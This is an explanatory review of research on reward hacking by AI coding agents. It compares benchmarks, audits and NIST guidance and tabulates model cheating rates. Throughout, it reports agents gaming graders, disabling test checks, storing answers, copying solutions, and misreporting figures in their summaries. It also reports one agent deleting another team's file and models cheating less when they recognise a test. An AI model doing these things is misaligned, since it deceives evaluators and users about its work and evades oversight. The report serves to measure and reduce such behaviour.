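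The result is encouraging, but it rests on only 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking among the 308 submissions used to compare the judges. People spot-checked the programs that no method had flagged but didn't review them all, so a hack that no method detected would probably have counted as honest work.

#### Why hidden tests worked better in SpecBench

SpecBench's hidden tests combine features that its visible tests cover separately, while EvilGenie's hidden tests were a random sample from the same pool as its visible tests. If that pool contains few large inputs, the hidden sample probably will too, and a program that returns 0 for large inputs can pass both the visible and hidden tests.

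The judge in *EvilGenie* also has an easier task because a contest solution is one short file that a model can read in full, whereas most SpecBench tasks call for thousands of lines. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues found signs that judging is harder when there is more code to read. Their judging models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the work spreads over several files.

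The judge and the hidden tests also measure different things. A judge asked whether an agent cheated should clear the one that built the SQL database whose features couldn't work together, because it made a real attempt at every feature. That verdict would be right for a study of cheating, but a buyer who needs a database would learn more from the hidden tests, most of which this database failed.

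### Auditing the tests before anyone uses them

Benchmark tests often also serve as the reward in training, where accepting a wrong patch teaches the model to write more like it. An audit tries to find tests that accept wrong patches in advance. Rajan gave a model 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked it to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. A second model then wrote a short program to run each passing patch and the developers' fix on 6 to 12 inputs and compare the results.

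With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks had a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%. The tests were the same, so an audit's result depends on the attacker as well as the benchmark.

Comparing each patch's behaviour with that of the developers' fix was essential. When the attacker couldn't see part of that fix, 31% of its supposed exploits were correct fixes, because the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one when the bug is small. But a patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong. Only 21.8% of the tasks accepted a Sonnet 5.5 patch that behaved differently from the developers' fix on an input mentioned in the issue.

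Rajan also checked whether real agents do better on the tasks with weak tests. Across 134 public submissions, agents passed these tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than others of similar difficulty. Most of the difference arose because some of the other tasks are very hard to pass, whether honestly or not, so it is only weak evidence of widespread exploitation.

#### Wrong fixes in training data

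The audit covered the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model whose developers had kept examples because the patches passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches beside the correct fixes, and 19.4% gave a different answer on a case the issue describes. A model reviewed those patches and judged 60 of them, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong. It judged that most of the others differed harmlessly, for example in ordering or formatting. One wrong patch loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have.

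A second model's review put the total at up to 10.5%, but no person labelled any of the cases. It is also unclear how much these cases harm training. Rajan cites one controlled experiment with short Python problems, in which leaky tests changed scores on new problems by only 0.20 points.

Repairing weak tests is harder than finding them. When a model wrote new tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of the tests failed on the correct fix. A judging model reported that seven tasks had been repaired, but running the tests showed that only one had. The judge was wrong in 16 of the 42 cases that could be checked this way, even after Rajan discarded tests that failed on the correct fix.

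The Qwen Team used a model to check whether each task's tests match its instructions. Measured against human labels, the model's F1 score was 81% on this question and 91% on whether the instructions were clear. The team also monitored the agent's actions during training. According to *The Verification Horizon*, the two measures together reduced the share of tasks solved by hacking from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of SWE-bench, while the share solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The 28.57% figure could be too low if the monitor missed some hacks.

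Tests can be weak without agents exploiting them. On DeepSWE, another benchmark of software repairs, Rajan's attacker found wrong patches that pass the tests on 9 of 112 tasks (8%). But of 1,344 passing patches from the public leaderboard, models judged only 12 (0.9%) to be wrong.

### NIST's advice to evaluators

Finished code doesn't show how the agent produced it. A patch copied from a website looks the same as one the agent worked out itself, and only the log of the agent's commands shows which it was.

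CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, built a model-based tool to search its old evaluation logs for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports that agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, agents found the solution elsewhere in 0.1% of logs and gamed the grader in another 0.2%, for example by disabling the checks inside tests. On an internal benchmark that asks agents to exploit a specific security flaw, agents passed by crashing the server instead in 4.8% of logs.

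NIST defines cheating by its effect on the measurement. An agent cheats if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. NIST's background page explains that this depends on what the evaluator intended, so nobody has to decide what the model understood. It adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because a model that does the work as intended may score below one that exploits them.

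Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators:

- review logs for cheating, with AI tools to help people cover more of them
- close loopholes and state the rules clearly in the task
- agree, for each benchmark, on what agents may and may not use

A follow-up post, CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, argues that such tools can help as agents work on tasks for longer.

There is good evidence that closing loopholes reduces exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Simple changes to the environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before.

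Stating the rules works less reliably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security puzzles under three prompts. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% without a warning to 8.5% with the sternest one, but four models cheated more when warned. In an earlier METR test, which Rogero (2026) reproduces in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a model hacked a task in 80% of runs, and this rose to 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer likely intended.

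Log review can also miss false passes. An agent that builds and tests JOIN, then builds and tests GROUP BY, leaves a log that looks like ordinary, careful work, even if the two don't function together.

### Rates for current models

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. A model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's page with others from a news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

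| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance, but those near the top are less certain. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that each variant ran five times. If that means 125 runs per model, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated once. The 4.1% isn't a whole number of runs out of 125, so the real number of runs must be larger or vary between models, but a handful of runs probably separates OpenAI's best models from Anthropic's.

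Gray Swan also counts behaviour other than gaming a test. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a large file that another team was using. That is bad behaviour, but it has little to do with whether a program that passes its tests is any good. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking what it counted.

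#### When the model knows it is a test

In November 2026 Goodhart Labs, which is developing its own benchmark of cheating, published *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick study of Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

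If a model cheats less when it recognises a test, a benchmark it recognises will understate how often it cheats in ordinary use. But Fable 5.2 may instead have treated the added sentence as a hint about the rules, much like an instruction not to cheat. The comparison covers one task and one added sentence, which peralice picked as the most informative of the prompt changes from an earlier post. peralice calls the findings very tentative.

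Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across the benchmark, and nearly all of those runs were in two environments. At first peralice thought the automatic grader was wrong about them, because the model's explanations sounded honest. But the code showed that Fable 5.2 had used slightly different numbers from the ones it reported. A reviewer who read only the model's summary would have missed this.

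Another trial used a programming task whose grader had a known weakness, and the target score was raised to make it hard to reach honestly. Fable 5.2 exploited the weakness. It did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the grader measured, and it tuned its code to the evaluation data. Its low rate of exploiting planted opportunities evidently didn't carry over to this task.

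Anthropic's own tests also suggest that models are often aware of being tested. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal state indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company says little about how this changed the model's behaviour, so the 43% figure doesn't show whether the audit makes the model look better than it is.

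### Why the rates can't be compared

GPT-5 shows how much a rate depends on the test. Both studies in this table used problems from LiveCodeBench, and *ImpossibleBench* also used SWE-bench.

| Setting | What counts | Rate for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| *EvilGenie*, clear problems | Stored answers | 0.7% |
| *EvilGenie*, nine ambiguous problems | Stored answers | 44.4% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, conflicting contest problems, strict prompt | Any pass | 1% |
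| The same problems, loose prompt | Any pass | 92% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, conflicting SWE-bench tasks, strict prompt | Any pass | 54% |

In the nine ambiguous problems, the tests accept only one of several valid answers or contradict the problem's rules, so some are almost impossible to pass honestly. Agents produce false passes more often when they can't pass honestly, and less often when the instructions clearly allow them to give up.

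The reported rate of cheating also depends on whether it is a share of passes or of all runs. Kouremetis reports that 37.1% of passes on Cybench involved cheating, while Hamin and Edelman, in their NIST study, found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, including those of failed runs. The models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of the time and solved 26.1% honestly, so cheating produced a pass in about 15% of all runs, which is still about fifty times NIST's figure. The studies used different models and different ways of finding cheats, and NIST describes its figure as a lower bound.

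The ranking of two models can also depend on the benchmark. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's test, but on Goodhart Labs' benchmark Opus 5.5 cheats roughly 30% of the time, about three times as often as Fable 5.2. The two organisations chose different situations to test, and a model may have learned to avoid one kind of shortcut but not another.

This also helps to explain why the studies Rogero lists disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* found that they generally do, except for Claude models, while SpecBench found smaller gaps in stronger models. *ImpossibleBench* measures willingness to break instructions, whereas weaker models can show larger gaps in SpecBench because they are less skilled. Rogero also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, cheated more often than any other public model METR had tried in that set-up. GPT-6.2 Sol's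 1.1% on Gray Swan's test five months later may reflect a real improvement, an easier test, or both.

Difficulty may matter most for large programs. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. The paper suggests that current training suppresses cheating only while the model can still solve the task honestly. A low cheating rate on short scenarios is therefore weak evidence that an agent won't cheat when it has to write a compiler.

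### What a low cheating rate leaves out

Most of these rates count acts such as tampering with a test, storing its answers or copying a solution. The SQL database would score zero on such a measure, and unintentional failures far outnumbered deliberate exploits in SpecBench.

Suppose that among 1,000 programs with perfect visible scores, 8 contain a deliberate cheat and another 200 have features that fail when used together. Training the model to stop cheating entirely would only lower the number of false passes from 208 to 200, a difference users would hardly notice.

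*EvilGenie* reports a smaller imbalance of this kind. On the clear problems, Claude Code stored test answers in 2.1% of its submissions and wrote heuristic solutions in 20.7%. Most of the heuristic programs failed even the visible tests. Six passed them, compared with one of the programs that stored answers.

Checking only whether the code is right avoids the question of intent. Rajan describes TestJack, which writes new tests for requirements a passing solution may have broken and keeps a test only if the known correct solution passes it. TestJack refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks. Rajan's own review of DeepSWE found wrong patches in 0.9% of passes. These error rates are closer to what a user needs to know than any cheating rate. However, they come from different benchmarks and standards of proof, and they mostly concern repairs to existing software. For whole programs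 written from scratch, the best measurements still come from SpecBench's hidden tests, and the newest models in that study date from early 2026.
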